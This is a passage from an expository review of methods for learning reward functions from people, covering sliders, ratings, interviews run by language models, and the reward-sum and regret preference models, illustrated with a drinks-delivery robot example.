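*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a person's real choices instead. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of videos of a spacecraft landing, and 11 practitioners tried to set eight reward weights to match those preferences. Five could see the total reward their weights gave each video, and their agents landed on the target 20% of the time on average. The reported spread is what we would expect if one person's agent always succeeded and the other four never did. The other six practitioners also saw the agreement score, and their agents landed on the target 63% of the time. They still changed their weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 in the first group. These groups are tiny, but the result suggests that people can use comparisons to check the reward numbers they write, as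 well as to replace them.

Some errors seem to come from inexperience. Novices who list every step as a goal or leave out necessary actions misunderstand what the software needs, and clearer videos or a simpler interface may prevent these errors. But trained people also ignore how rewards accumulate, even with only four numbers to choose, so a designer can't expect to remove that error by explaining the interface better. Booth and colleagues note that earlier research found the same short-sightedness in non-experts who rewarded an agent as it learned.

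### When hand-written numbers work

The case against numbers starts from the premise that novices misstate values. These studies show that people often write numbers that don't produce the behaviour they have in mind, but novices aren't the only ones who do this, and it depends heavily on the task. Novices have the best chance of success when there is one clear end result, every action has a certain outcome, and the agent can't collect the same reward repeatedly, because the size of the numbers then hardly matters.

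The size of a reward weight starts to matter when objectives compete. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, a 2025 paper on simulated arms that point at and track targets, reports that when the reward function ignored effort, changing the weight on distance from the target by a factor of up to about 1,000 made hardly any difference. Once effort counted too, weighting it too heavily made the arm fail its task, though a fairly wide range of combinations of weights still worked.

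Asking the manager for c is safer than asking her to fill in a table, because she values a minute and a spill as parts of a finished delivery. She doesn't have to give points to holding the drink or reaching the door, and the software adds up the minutes and spills. But c is harder to supply than most of the numbers in Rani and colleagues' tables, because she has to weigh two things she cares about against each other. A rough figure will do if it falls on the same side of 30 as her true value.

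Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose that non-experts name what matters and that comparison queries determine the weights. People list their objectives and ask why each one is important until they reach something they value for its own sake. Someone who wants a car to avoid traffic and roadworks may find that both are ways to save time. This could catch the mistake of rewarding intermediate steps, such as holding a suitcase when the goal is to get it somewhere. The software then shows people pairs of imagined trips, and each choice of the better trip rules out some of the remaining combinations of weights.

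Shi and Knox haven't tested the process on people. It also assumes that someone can judge trips the agent may never make. Like Regan and Boutilier's system, it permanently discards whatever contradicts an answer, even if the answer was careless.

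## Sliders, ratings and conversation as alternatives to a bare choice

When the office manager picks route B over route A, the designer learns that c is above 30 but not how far above. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. If the designer is 90% sure that the manager will pick route B, the choice carries only about half a bit. A seven-point rating can carry up to 2.8 bits and a slider with 21 positions up to 4.4 bits, but only if people make no mistakes and use every point on the scale equally often.

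### A slider between two robot paths

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, let people compare two robot paths by moving a slider. The middle means that the paths are equally good, and each end means a strong preference for one of them. For the delivery robot's two routes, their model of a person who makes no mistakes is:

slider position = (R(B) − R(A)) / β, cut off at −1 and 1

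Here β is the difference in reward at which the person pushes the slider all the way to one end. Some people do that for small differences and others hardly ever do, so the software has to estimate β for each person along with the weights.

Suppose the manager pushes the slider all the way to the end once one route is at least five minutes better than the other, so β = 5. With c = 40, route B is one minute better than route A, and she puts the slider at 0.2. To find β, the designer also asks her to compare a clean five-minute trip with a clean eight-minute one. She puts the slider at 0.6 for this three-minute difference, so β = 3/0.6 = 5. The designer can then use her first answer to solve 0.1c − 3 = 0.2 × 5, which gives c = 40. This takes two slider answers instead of about seven choices. If she had pushed the slider to the end for route B, the designer would know only that c is at least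 80, which is still more than the designer would learn from a choice.

Wilde and colleagues first tested the slider on simulated people with preferences about how a car should drive, using ten features such as speed and distance to other cars. They compared it with a choice that included an "about equal" option. After 20 questions, the weights learned from the slider were closer to the true ones. On a score that is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions, the slider reached nearly 0.9 and the choice just under 0.8 when the software picked informative questions. The car's driving could improve only a little, because the weights learned from choices already led to about 97% of the best possible reward.

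In two experiments, real people then trained a robot to serve a drink. The robot's paths differed in which drink it served, how fast and how high it moved, and how it dealt with a pan in its way. Each person answered ten questions in each format. The prediction score in the table is the logarithm of the probability the learned model gave to the person's answers to ten new slider questions, so a score closer to zero is better.

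| | Slider, random questions | Choice, random questions | Slider, informative questions | Choice, informative questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18 | 18 | 14 | 14 |
| Prediction score | −36.2 | −51.2 | −28.8 | −46.0 |
| How well the robot's path fits (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Ease of use (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Expressiveness (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

The slider led to much better predictions (p < 0.001), but people weren't significantly happier with the path the robot chose. Pommeranz and colleagues had guessed that people accept extra effort in return for expressiveness, but these participants found the slider harder to use (p < 0.01) and no more expressive.

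The prediction test also favours the slider, because ten slider answers reveal more about how a person uses a slider than ten choices do. If the scores are natural logarithms, a program that treated all 21 positions as equally likely would score about −30, better than both models learned from choices. Those models may have been bad at guessing slider positions but not at picking paths. Wilde and colleagues repeated the test in the first experiment with a mixture of slider answers and choices, and the slider still did better, but half of the mixture was slider answers.

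### When a slider is worth its errors

The slider model assumes that people can judge ratios, since a position of 0.4 has to mean a preference exactly twice as strong as 0.2. Zintgraf and colleagues chose not to ask people how strong their preferences were because they doubted that a scale could represent this. The slider study by Wilde and colleagues gives this doubt some support. In its main simulations, the error in the chosen slider position had a standard deviation of 0.1, but in a pilot with three real people, a standard deviation of 0.35 fitted best. Wilde and colleagues think this suggests that their model of the user may be inaccurate.

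If the manager slips by 0.35 on the question about routes A and B, the estimate of c changes by 17.5. With slips of that size, she would put the slider on route A's side about a quarter of the time, even though she prefers route B.

The table shows roughly how much the designer learns about the right slider position from an answer. It assumes that every position is equally likely to be right, and that the same slips affect choices and slider answers.

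| Standard deviation of the slips | Choice | Slider with 21 positions |
|---|---|---|
| No slips | 1 bit | 4.4 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.9 bits | 2.3 bits |
| 0.35 | 0.5 bits | 0.9 bits |

Slips remove most, but not all, of the slider's advantage. Suppose the manager answers the question about routes A and B many times, the slips are independent, and the designer knows β and the typical size of a slip. To estimate c with a standard error of 5, the designer needs about 12 slider answers or 22 choices. The slider is then the better format if moving it takes less than 1.8 times as long as choosing.

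This calculation changes if people make smaller errors when they only have to choose. If the standard deviation for choices were 0.25, about 12 choices would be enough, and the slider would have no advantage. Wilde and colleagues fitted a single standard deviation to both formats and don't report answer times, so a designer would have to run a pilot to measure the size of the errors and the answer times in each format.

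A wrong estimate of β matters less for the choice between these two routes. If the manager puts the slider at 0.2, a designer who assumes β is 10 infers c is 50, and one who assumes β is 2.5 infers c is 35. Both send the robot along route B, because β doesn't affect which side of the midpoint the manager chooses. The error matters when the designer uses the inferred c for other routes.

### Ratings and comparisons of translations

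When people give ratings, they judge one item at a time. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) found no clear advantage in consistency. In that study, university students who spoke German and English judged machine translations of TED talks. One group rated 800 translations on a five-point scale. Another group saw the same translations in 400 pairs and picked the better one or said they had no preference. Both groups judged some of the items twice.

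The agreement figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| | Five-point ratings | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 16 | 14 |
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, after standardizing each rater's scores | 0.28 | |
| Agreement of raters with their own earlier answers | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Agreement between the most consistent raters | 0.51 (8 raters) | 0.39 (5 raters) |
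| Ease (1 to 10) | 4.8 | 5.7 |

People who compared pairs of translations were more consistent with their own earlier judgments than people who gave ratings, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). They also found the task slightly easier, except when the two translations were similar or similarly bad. People who gave ratings struggled to weigh different kinds of error against each other, just as the manager struggles to weigh minutes against spills.

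Ratings had a higher alpha than pairs when the researchers kept only the most consistent raters, but this result depends on the cut-offs they chose. When they dropped the most disputed translations instead, pairs had a slightly higher alpha (0.35 against 0.32). The two alphas are also calculated on different types of scale, so small differences between them mean little.

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a program to predict the raters' judgements and used its predictions as rewards for a translation system. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with pairs. Human error can't be the main reason ratings did slightly better, because the scores were almost the same (28.2 and 27.8) when the researchers replaced people's answers with judgements computed from reference translations. The learning method worked better with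 ratings. Keeping only the consistent raters nearly doubled the agreement between ratings but left the final score at 28.1, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily produce a better system.

Ratings can also fail as training data. In an earlier project, an online shop collected 148,000 ratings of translated product titles on a five-star scale, but a translation system trained on them didn't improve as hoped. The same methods had worked with simulated ratings, so Kreutzer and colleagues blamed the quality of the real ones. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) raises a similar concern about comparisons, which researchers had recommended for training language models without checking how reliable people's answers were.

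### What calibration for each person can correct

To standardize ratings, researchers subtract each person's average and divide by how widely that person's ratings vary. If the manager rates three routes 6, 7 and 8 and a stricter colleague rates them 1, 3 and 5, their standardized ratings are identical. This helps when many people rate the same items for one system. It would be misleading if the colleague had rated worse routes, because her low average would then be justified and standardizing would remove it. Standardizing also removes any real difference in how much two people care, such as when spills and delays both matter twice as much to the colleague as to the manager.

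A designer who wants only one person's weights doesn't need this correction. The manager's c comes from the ratio between the points she takes off for extra minutes and for the spill risk, and being stricter overall doesn't change that ratio.

The ratio is wrong if her points aren't all worth the same. Suppose her true c is 90, so route A is as bad as a clean trip of 14 minutes, and she rates clean trips like this:

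| Clean trip | Her rating |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 |
| 8 minutes | 7 |
| 11 minutes | 5 |
| 14 minutes | 4 |

She also gives route A a rating of 4. A designer who sees only her ratings for the trips of five and eight minutes assumes that each point is worth one minute and infers that c is 60. With her ratings for two more clean trips, the designer can see that a rating of 4 corresponds to 14 minutes and correctly infers that c is 90.

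This works only if she uses the scale the same way throughout, and the inconsistent PRISM ratings of chatbot answers give some reason to doubt that people do. A calibration from the start of a session can't correct for later changes in how she uses the scale, or for a misjudged probability. If she treats the 10% spill risk as 17%, she will rate route A too low even if she uses the scale evenly.

### Ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers

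Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked people to judge answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model, both in pairs and on a seven-point scale. They checked whether the higher-rated answer was also the one people preferred in a direct comparison. The two formats gave different results for 59% of 500 pairs.

Most of these differences involve ties.

| Result for the pair | Share of pairs |
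|---|---|
| Both formats gave the same result | 41% |
| One format gave a tie and the other a winner | 45% |
| The formats gave opposite winners | 14% |

People disagree with one another even when the format stays the same. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the combined choices of three others, counting half a point when only one side reported a tie, and found 63% agreement. When we score agreement between formats the same way, it is also 63%. The comparison is rough because the two figures may combine different numbers of people's answers, but it suggests that changing the format may alter the results no more than asking someone else would.

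The seven-point scale also gave less detail than seven levels allow, because about 80% of the answers scored above 4 and many got a 7. As a result, 41% of pairs were tied on ratings, compared with 31% in direct comparisons, which can separate two answers that both deserve a 7. Current language models write much better answers than Alpaca-7B did, which probably pushes even more ratings to the top of the scale.

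Rating many items takes fewer judgements than comparing every pair. Five answers to the same question require five ratings but ten comparisons. For training, Bansal and colleagues collected both kinds of judgement from OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of from people. They paid $150 for 24,600 ratings and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, requesting each comparison twice with the order of the answers reversed.

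Researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers by Alpaca-7B. People then compared the chosen answers with a stronger model's.

| How people judged the results | Gain from training on ratings | Gain from training on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Ratings | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The gains are increases in the percentage of questions on which Alpaca-7B's answer won. Each format did better when people also used it for judging. With 553 test questions, chance typically moves each percentage by about two points, so the difference in the second row means little. Comparisons had a clear advantage when people judged by comparing answers, but not when they gave ratings. A designer testing which format trains a better model could therefore get either answer, depending on how they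 run the test.

### Letting a language model ask the questions

Sliders and ratings let people express how strongly they feel, but only about options the designer has thought of. In a conversation, people can also explain their reasons. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 interview people for five minutes about one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. Depending on the group, GPT-4 generated concrete cases for people to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open questions. Other people described their preferences in writing without being asked any questions, and some of those in the article group labelled existing articles instead. 388 people took part, with about 20 to 30 for each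 combination of subject and method.

Afterwards, everyone judged new cases, and GPT-4 used each person's earlier answers to estimate the probability that they would say yes. An estimate of 80% scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. Li and colleagues calculated how much this score improved after each minute of questioning and measured the area under the resulting curve. If two methods both raise the score by 0.1, but one does so in the first minute and the other only in the fifth, the faster method has the larger area.

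By this measure, interviews did better than written descriptions in 7 of 10 comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three subjects, although the difference for stealing bread could be due to chance. The interviews' advantage was smaller and less certain on a measure that ignores how confident the predictions are. People generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding, especially when they judged cases or answered yes-or-no questions.

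For email addresses, written descriptions made the predictions slightly worse than no information. This could be noise, but some people had stated rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". Asking about a concrete case can reveal such a mistake before the software relies on the rule.

The time measure leaves out the seconds people spent waiting for GPT-4 to reply, so the real interviews were less efficient than the curves show. The study also had no group that compared options in pairs, the method most reward-learning systems use, so it can't show whether a conversation is better. Li and colleagues checked whether the interviews had changed people's preferences, and found that about the same share of people said yes to each new case with and without an interview. But this check would miss changes that cancelled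 out, such as one person becoming stricter about stealing and another more lenient.

### Sixteen minutes on respect

*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) used conversation to learn a reward function for an agent that acts over many steps. Of the 30 participants, 21 taught a simulated farmer to behave respectfully. The farmer shared a grid with three other farmers, who each had an orchard, and could pick apples or collect garbage.

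The conversation went as follows:

1. The participant watched a few varied clips and explained in one to three sentences whether the farmer was being respectful.
2. GPT-4 Turbo guessed which features the participant cared about, such as staying in one's own orchard, and suggested others to consider.
3. The participant corrected the guess and could explain the first clips again.
4. The system asked about further clips that it was unsure how to judge.

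A language model then used the conversation to classify new clips as respectful or not. The researchers measured its balanced accuracy, which averages its success rates on respectful and disrespectful clips, so guessing would score 50%.

| Basis for the predictions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 68% |
| Only the explanations from step 1 | 59% |
| 30 clips labelled by the same person, without explanations | 59% |
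| 30 clips from each participant, pooled | 48% |

Blair and colleagues credit structured reflection with the improvement from 59% to 68% (p = 0.002). But the conversation also included the extra clips from step 4, and the study doesn't separate the effect of the clips from that of reflection.

The conversation and the labelling both improved predictions by about 1.1 points per minute. The conversation took 16 minutes on average and led to predictions 18 points better than guessing. People took about 14 minutes to label 50 clips, so the 30 labels that brought a 9-point gain took roughly eight minutes. More labels would probably have brought smaller gains, so the conversation may still be the better use of 16 minutes. The comparison is also uneven because the labels were used to train a simple neural network, while the conversation was given to a language model with a lot of prior knowledge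 about respect.

The other nine participants decided whether a self-driving car should stay on course or swerve when an accident was unavoidable. Blair and colleagues report that people's ideas of good behaviour varied widely in both studies, and that their system captured those ideas more accurately than the simpler methods did.

The definitions of respect show that a designer who fixes the features in advance can miss some that matter to people. Participants mentioned 12 features in total. One person cared only about whether the farmer stayed in its own orchard, while three used seven features each, and only one pair of participants used exactly the same set. No choice of weights can make up for a feature that isn't in the reward function. But when GPT-4 Turbo suggests features, it may also shape the preferences it is meant to discover. Someone who had never thought about garbage may start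 to consider it a matter of respect because the software mentioned it.

Both conversation studies used models much less capable than today's. Li and colleagues expected more capable models to generate better questions, and newer models might also make better use of the answers. A newer model can't prevent people from stating rules they don't follow, but it may be quicker to test those rules with an example.

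Both systems predicted a yes or a no, not how strongly people felt, so a designer would still need choices, ratings or a slider to find out how many minutes of delay are as bad as a spill. Conversation can reduce the number of weights that have to be measured this way. With separate values of c for coffee and water, the manager faced 14 comparisons. If she mentions that water on the tiled floor hardly bothers her, the designer can skip the seven about water. "Hardly" might mean a c of 2 or a c of 10, but the robot should take route A with water in either case.

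## What a choice between two robot behaviours is taken to mean

The designer must assume a preference model to infer a value for c from the office manager's choice between two robot trips, even if the manager makes no mistakes. The Bradley-Terry formula used so far compares the total rewards of the two trips, which makes sense if the manager is comparing how they turned out. If she is comparing how well the robot decided, the same choice can imply a very different c.

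### Adding up rewards or judging decisions

The usual assumption, that people compare the sums of the rewards in two clips of behaviour, is called the reward-sum model.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes an alternative, in which people compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. The paper calls this shortfall regret. For an action a that the robot takes in a state s, it is:

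regret(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

V*(s) is the highest total reward the robot can expect from s onwards. Q*(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a and then behaves perfectly. The regret of a clip is the sum over its actions, and people tend to prefer the clip with less of it:

P(person chooses X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(regret(Y) − regret(X)))

Regan and Boutilier used "regret" for a policy's shortfall under an unknown reward function. In this model the reward function is fixed.

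Suppose the manager's c is 40 and she watches recordings of finished trips. Route B is the best route, with an expected reward of −8. Route A has an expected reward of −9, so choosing it has a regret of 1 whether or not the robot spills the drink. A third route takes 35 minutes and never causes a spill, so its reward is −35 and its regret is 27.

| Trips she compares | Chance that she picks route A if she compares sums | Chance that she picks route A if she compares regret |
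|---|---|---|
| Route A without a spill (5 minutes), or route B (8 minutes) | 95% | 27% |
| Route A with a spill (5 minutes), or the 35-minute route | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

The models predict opposite choices in both rows. In the first row, the robot took a bad risk that turned out well. The 2022 paper gives the example of buying a lottery ticket that happens to win, which a person who compares sums approves of. In the second row, the robot took a small risk that turned out badly.

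The designer showed the manager finished trips to keep probabilities out of the question. If the designer assumes she compares the trips' total rewards, her choice of the trip with the spill would imply that c is below 30. But if she is judging the decisions behind the trips, she picks that trip whenever c is below 300, because −5 − 0.1c equals −35 at c = 300. So if c is actually between 30 and 300, the designer wrongly concludes that it is below 30 and sends the robot down route A.

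The models also make different predictions about clips that stop before the task is finished. If one robot drives towards the office for three minutes and another drives into a dead end for three minutes, both lose three points. The reward-sum model therefore predicts that people are equally likely to choose either clip, while the regret model predicts that they will prefer the first. The two models make the same predictions if both clips start in the same place and run to the end of the task, and the environment is deterministic.

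According to the 2022 paper, enough choices can identify the reward function under the regret model but not under the reward-sum model. One reason is that adding two points to every minute raises the sum of any three-minute clip by six, so it doesn't affect any choice between two such clips. But it would change the robot's behaviour, because a robot that had been losing a point per minute would now gain one, and could keep gaining points by not finishing the delivery. To rule out such a change under the reward-sum model, a designer needs pairs in which one clip ends earlier than the other.

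### Bringing people's choices closer to a model

The 2022 paper also reports that regret predicted people's choices better than reward sums in a simple driving game, and tended to lead to better policies. A designer could respond by changing the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people choose instead. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training an agent on people's choices.)

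Their participants learned a game in which a van loses a point or two for each move, gains a point for a coin, earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. They then chose between pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. Because the researchers had taught everyone the points, they could work out which clip each model favoured. They ran three studies, each with a control group:

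- **Showing the numbers:** 64 people saw the reward sum of each clip, 65 saw its regret (labelled "opportunity cost") and 50 saw neither. Nobody told them to use the figures.
- **Training:** Ten people per group learned to calculate either the sum or the best final score still possible after the clip, which ranks clips the same way as regret in this game. They practised with feedback before making 50 choices each.
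- **Rewording:** Nine people per group answered "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for reward sums) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added two follow-up studies in a 2026 version of the paper. In one, ten people per group trained on the van game and then made choices in a spaceship game with different point values. The table shows how often people picked the clip that the model predicted.

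| Study | Reward sum: control | Reward sum: influenced | Regret: control | Regret: influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 49% | 75% | 56% | 76% |
| Training | 54% | 76% | 69% | 75% |
| Training, then a new game | 60% | 86% | 73% | 73% |
| Rewording | 55% | 65% | 70% | 69% |

In all four control groups, choices matched regret more often than reward sums, by 7 to 15 percentage points. That counts against the standard assumption, but regret doesn't describe people well either, since 27% to 44% of the control groups' choices didn't match it.

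Showing people the numbers and training them in the same game each brought their choices closer to both models. Rewording the question brought choices closer to the reward-sum model (p = 0.016) but not to the regret model. The results of these small studies are less certain than their p-values suggest, because the tests treat all choices as independent even though each person made about 50. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people in the rewording study and 19 of the 49 in the training study for poor understanding or attention, so novices who struggle with points might respond differently.

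The researchers then learned a reward function from each group's choices and counted how often it led to near-optimal behaviour, meaning that the van's score was at least 90% of the way from that of random driving to the best possible. Showing people the numbers made near-optimal behaviour more common for nearly every amount of data. Both rewordings also helped, even though the one for regret had hardly changed how well people's choices matched the model. Each group had nine people, so chance may explain part of that.

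Training people to compare reward sums had the opposite effect. Their choices matched the model much better than the control group's, but the reward functions learned from them led to near-optimal behaviour less often. Even choices that match a model perfectly can't provide information about comparisons missing from the questions, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected that there were too few pairs in which one clip reached the destination early. The results improved when they added 50 artificial answers about such pairs.

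Showing people sums or regrets makes them deal with numbers again, which choices were meant to avoid. It also requires the designer to know the reward function already. To tell the manager that route A has a regret of 1, the designer would need to know that her c is 40. The researchers present this study only as a proof of concept.

The researchers consider training practical, but it turned the choice into a calculation. After training, they asked people which path had the highest score so far, or the highest possible final score. The manager couldn't answer such a question, because she has no points for spills and minutes to add up. Training can also make people follow a rule they don't believe in. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained on reward sums rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for people trained on regret.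 In the spaceship study, people trained on regret found it harder to focus than those trained on sums, and felt less able to work out the quantity they had learned. The researchers think fatigue explains why training on regret had no effect on people's choices in that study.

Rewording the question is easy and needs no points. A designer could ask the manager which trip turned out better, or on which trip the robot chose the better route. But people may not read a question as intended. In the other follow-up, where tunnels moved the van to a random place, the researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make them consider where the van ended up. The question moved their choices significantly towards regret, which the researchers hadn't intended. Another group was asked the question about decision-making, and their choices matched regret slightly less often than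 the control group's (61% against 66%), though the difference could be chance.

These differences matter most for agents that act over many steps. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that chatbot training mostly treats each answer as a single step, and that the preference models are largely the same in that case.

### What people believe the robot can do

The regret model compares a clip with perfect behaviour, but people may not expect a robot to behave perfectly. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a car that learns to follow it imperfectly may go over the edge. Their belief-based model keeps the regret model's structure but replaces perfect behaviour with the behaviour the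 person expects from the agent.

To test whether such beliefs affect choices, they recruited 259 people online and assigned them to three groups. One group watched a simulated self-driving car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed a faster manoeuvre that would be riskier if the car performed it badly, such as overtaking a slow car instead of staying behind it.

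After attention checks and balancing, the researchers analysed 46 people per group, using only answers given with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015), but the effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would prefer more cautious driving about two times in three. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

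People who had seen the crash also described the car's abilities less favourably, which fits the researchers' explanation. But a crash video may make people think about accidents in general, and the study can't separate that from a belief about this particular car.

For the drinks robot, the manager's belief about the spill risk has the same effect as a misjudged probability. If the designer shows her clips of the two routes without mentioning the 10% spill risk, she answers using her own estimate. If she has recently seen the robot drop a tray and assumes a risk of 20%, the routes tie for her at c = 15 instead of 30.

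Dandekar and colleagues argue that people should judge clips by what the agent will be able to do after training. In a simplified setting, they prove that if a person misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected total reward, where γ is the discount rate. With a discount rate of 0.95, misjudging an action by one point could reduce that total by up to 20 points.

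The loss was much smaller in a simulation of a clumsy agent near a cliff. When half of the agent's moves were random, it scored −7.4 if the simulated person knew this and −8.5 if that person assumed perfect control. Underestimating a capable agent lowered the score more. An agent with perfect control scored 7.9 if the person knew it, but between 1.7 and 3.5 if the person assumed that 10% to 50% of its moves were random. The correct belief didn't always lead to the best score. When 10% of the moves were random, the agent scored 3.1 if the person wrongly assumed perfect control and 1.5 if the person knew the true rate.

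The researchers suggest telling people about the agent's known limits, or regularly showing them its latest behaviour during training. Telling people about the limits may not be enough if they know they are training a machine. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach an AI system a norm.

### Telling people what a question is about

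People may also compare clips on features other than the ones the designer wants to learn about. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied a robot that learned from demonstrations in which the teacher neglected some features. Their method discards what the robot inferred about those features and chooses questions that target them. It can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

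The researchers tested both ideas with 12 people and a simulated robot arm carrying a mug of coffee. Participants were told that the robot should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from the laptop and from a person. In one task the robot hadn't learned how to treat the laptop, and in the other, the person. Each participant did both tasks under four conditions, making ten choices each time, for a total of 80 choices per person. In the conditions with explanations, participants read what the robot was uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and were told to focus on it.

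| Questions | Workload (0 to 100) | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Targeted | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Usual, with explanation | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Targeted, with explanation | 17.2 | 2.08 |

Targeted questions and explanations each improved how well the robot had learned the intended reward function after ten choices (p < 0.001 for both). Separately, they helped about equally, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). Explanations also lowered the workload and made the questions easier to answer and understand. People ranked the conditions with explanations higher, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.23).

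With both changes, the average improvement over the usual questions was 5.8 times the standard deviation of the improvement, which is very large for a study of 12 people. This is partly because the participants had little room to differ, since they all had the same objectives and the robot began each task with the same mistaken beliefs, which came from simulated demonstrations. The researchers also told the software which feature the demonstrations had neglected, whereas a real robot would have to work this out and could get it wrong. *CRED* (2026), a study of question selection with 25 people, also fixed the true reward function through its instructions.

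The explanations also depend on a preference model, which assumes that a person who reads one compares the clips on the named feature alone. The instruction makes that assumption more accurate, much as rewording the question moved people towards reward sums. But it also removes the trade-off between features. If the designer tells the manager to focus on spills, she'll pick the spill-free route every time, and the designer won't learn how many minutes a spill is worth.

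Merker and colleagues found this problem in simulation. When one feature was neglected, explanations helped for the first few questions, but performance then declined because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. Some real participants noticed the problem too. One wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features without guidance. The researchers suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but they haven't tested when to do this or whether the changing instructions would confuse people.

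### Whether the error has only moved

These studies support the objection that replacing numbers with choices may only move the error from the user's answer to the designer's assumption. If the manager says that a spill is as bad as 40 minutes of delay, she can look at her number and correct it, but if the designer calculates c from her choices, the manager doesn't see the formula and wouldn't know that c was wrong.

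The objection also applies to numbers, but less strongly. For example, the software had to assume a range of delays to calculate c from how the manager divided 100 points between spills and delay. A value of c stated in minutes needs less interpretation, but it can still be wrong for the reasons that led designers to prefer choices to numbers.

Defenders of choices can reply that a preference model is the same for everyone, so researchers can test it on many people and correct it once, whereas they would have to find each person's misstated number separately. The best evidence for this reply is that the standard model, based on reward sums, fitted worse than one based on regret in the 2022 paper and in every control group of the later studies, so designers can now use the regret model instead. However, these results come from overlapping research teams and similar grid games.

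These results also come from people who had learned the points beforehand. The researchers needed a known reward function to tell which model was right, so they tested how people apply values that someone else gives them. Participants in Merker and colleagues' study were also assigned objectives. Dandekar and colleagues let people use their own preferences about driving, so they could show that choices changed but not which choices were correct.

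A designer can test a model on people's own preferences by checking whether it predicts their new choices, but a wrong model can pass this test. Suppose the manager judges decisions, her c is 40, and every question compares a five-minute trip on route A that ended in a spill with a longer clean trip. She picks the trip with the spill whenever the clean one takes more than nine minutes (5 + 10% of 40), because she counts the 10% risk and not the spill itself. A designer who assumes reward sums infers that c is 4, since 5 + 4 = 9. If she makes no mistakes, that value predicts all her answers to further questions of this kind, although it is a tenth of the true value.

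A designer can correct a model for many users at once only if they make the same errors. If most people compare decisions, the designer can switch to the regret model for everyone. Beliefs about a robot's abilities probably vary more, because they depend on what each person has seen it do. Dandekar and colleagues needed dozens of people per group to detect a small average effect, and a designer couldn't detect an effect that small from one manager's answers to 16 questions.

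The designer can still use the clean trips in the first row of the earlier table to check which comparison a manager is making. The five-minute trip on route A has a higher sum than the eight-minute trip on route B whatever her c is. If she repeatedly picks route B, she is judging the risk the robot took, or she dislikes something about route A that the designer left out. If she picks route A, she may be comparing sums, or judging decisions with a c below 30. The designer can then ask her what she was comparing before calculating c from her other choices.
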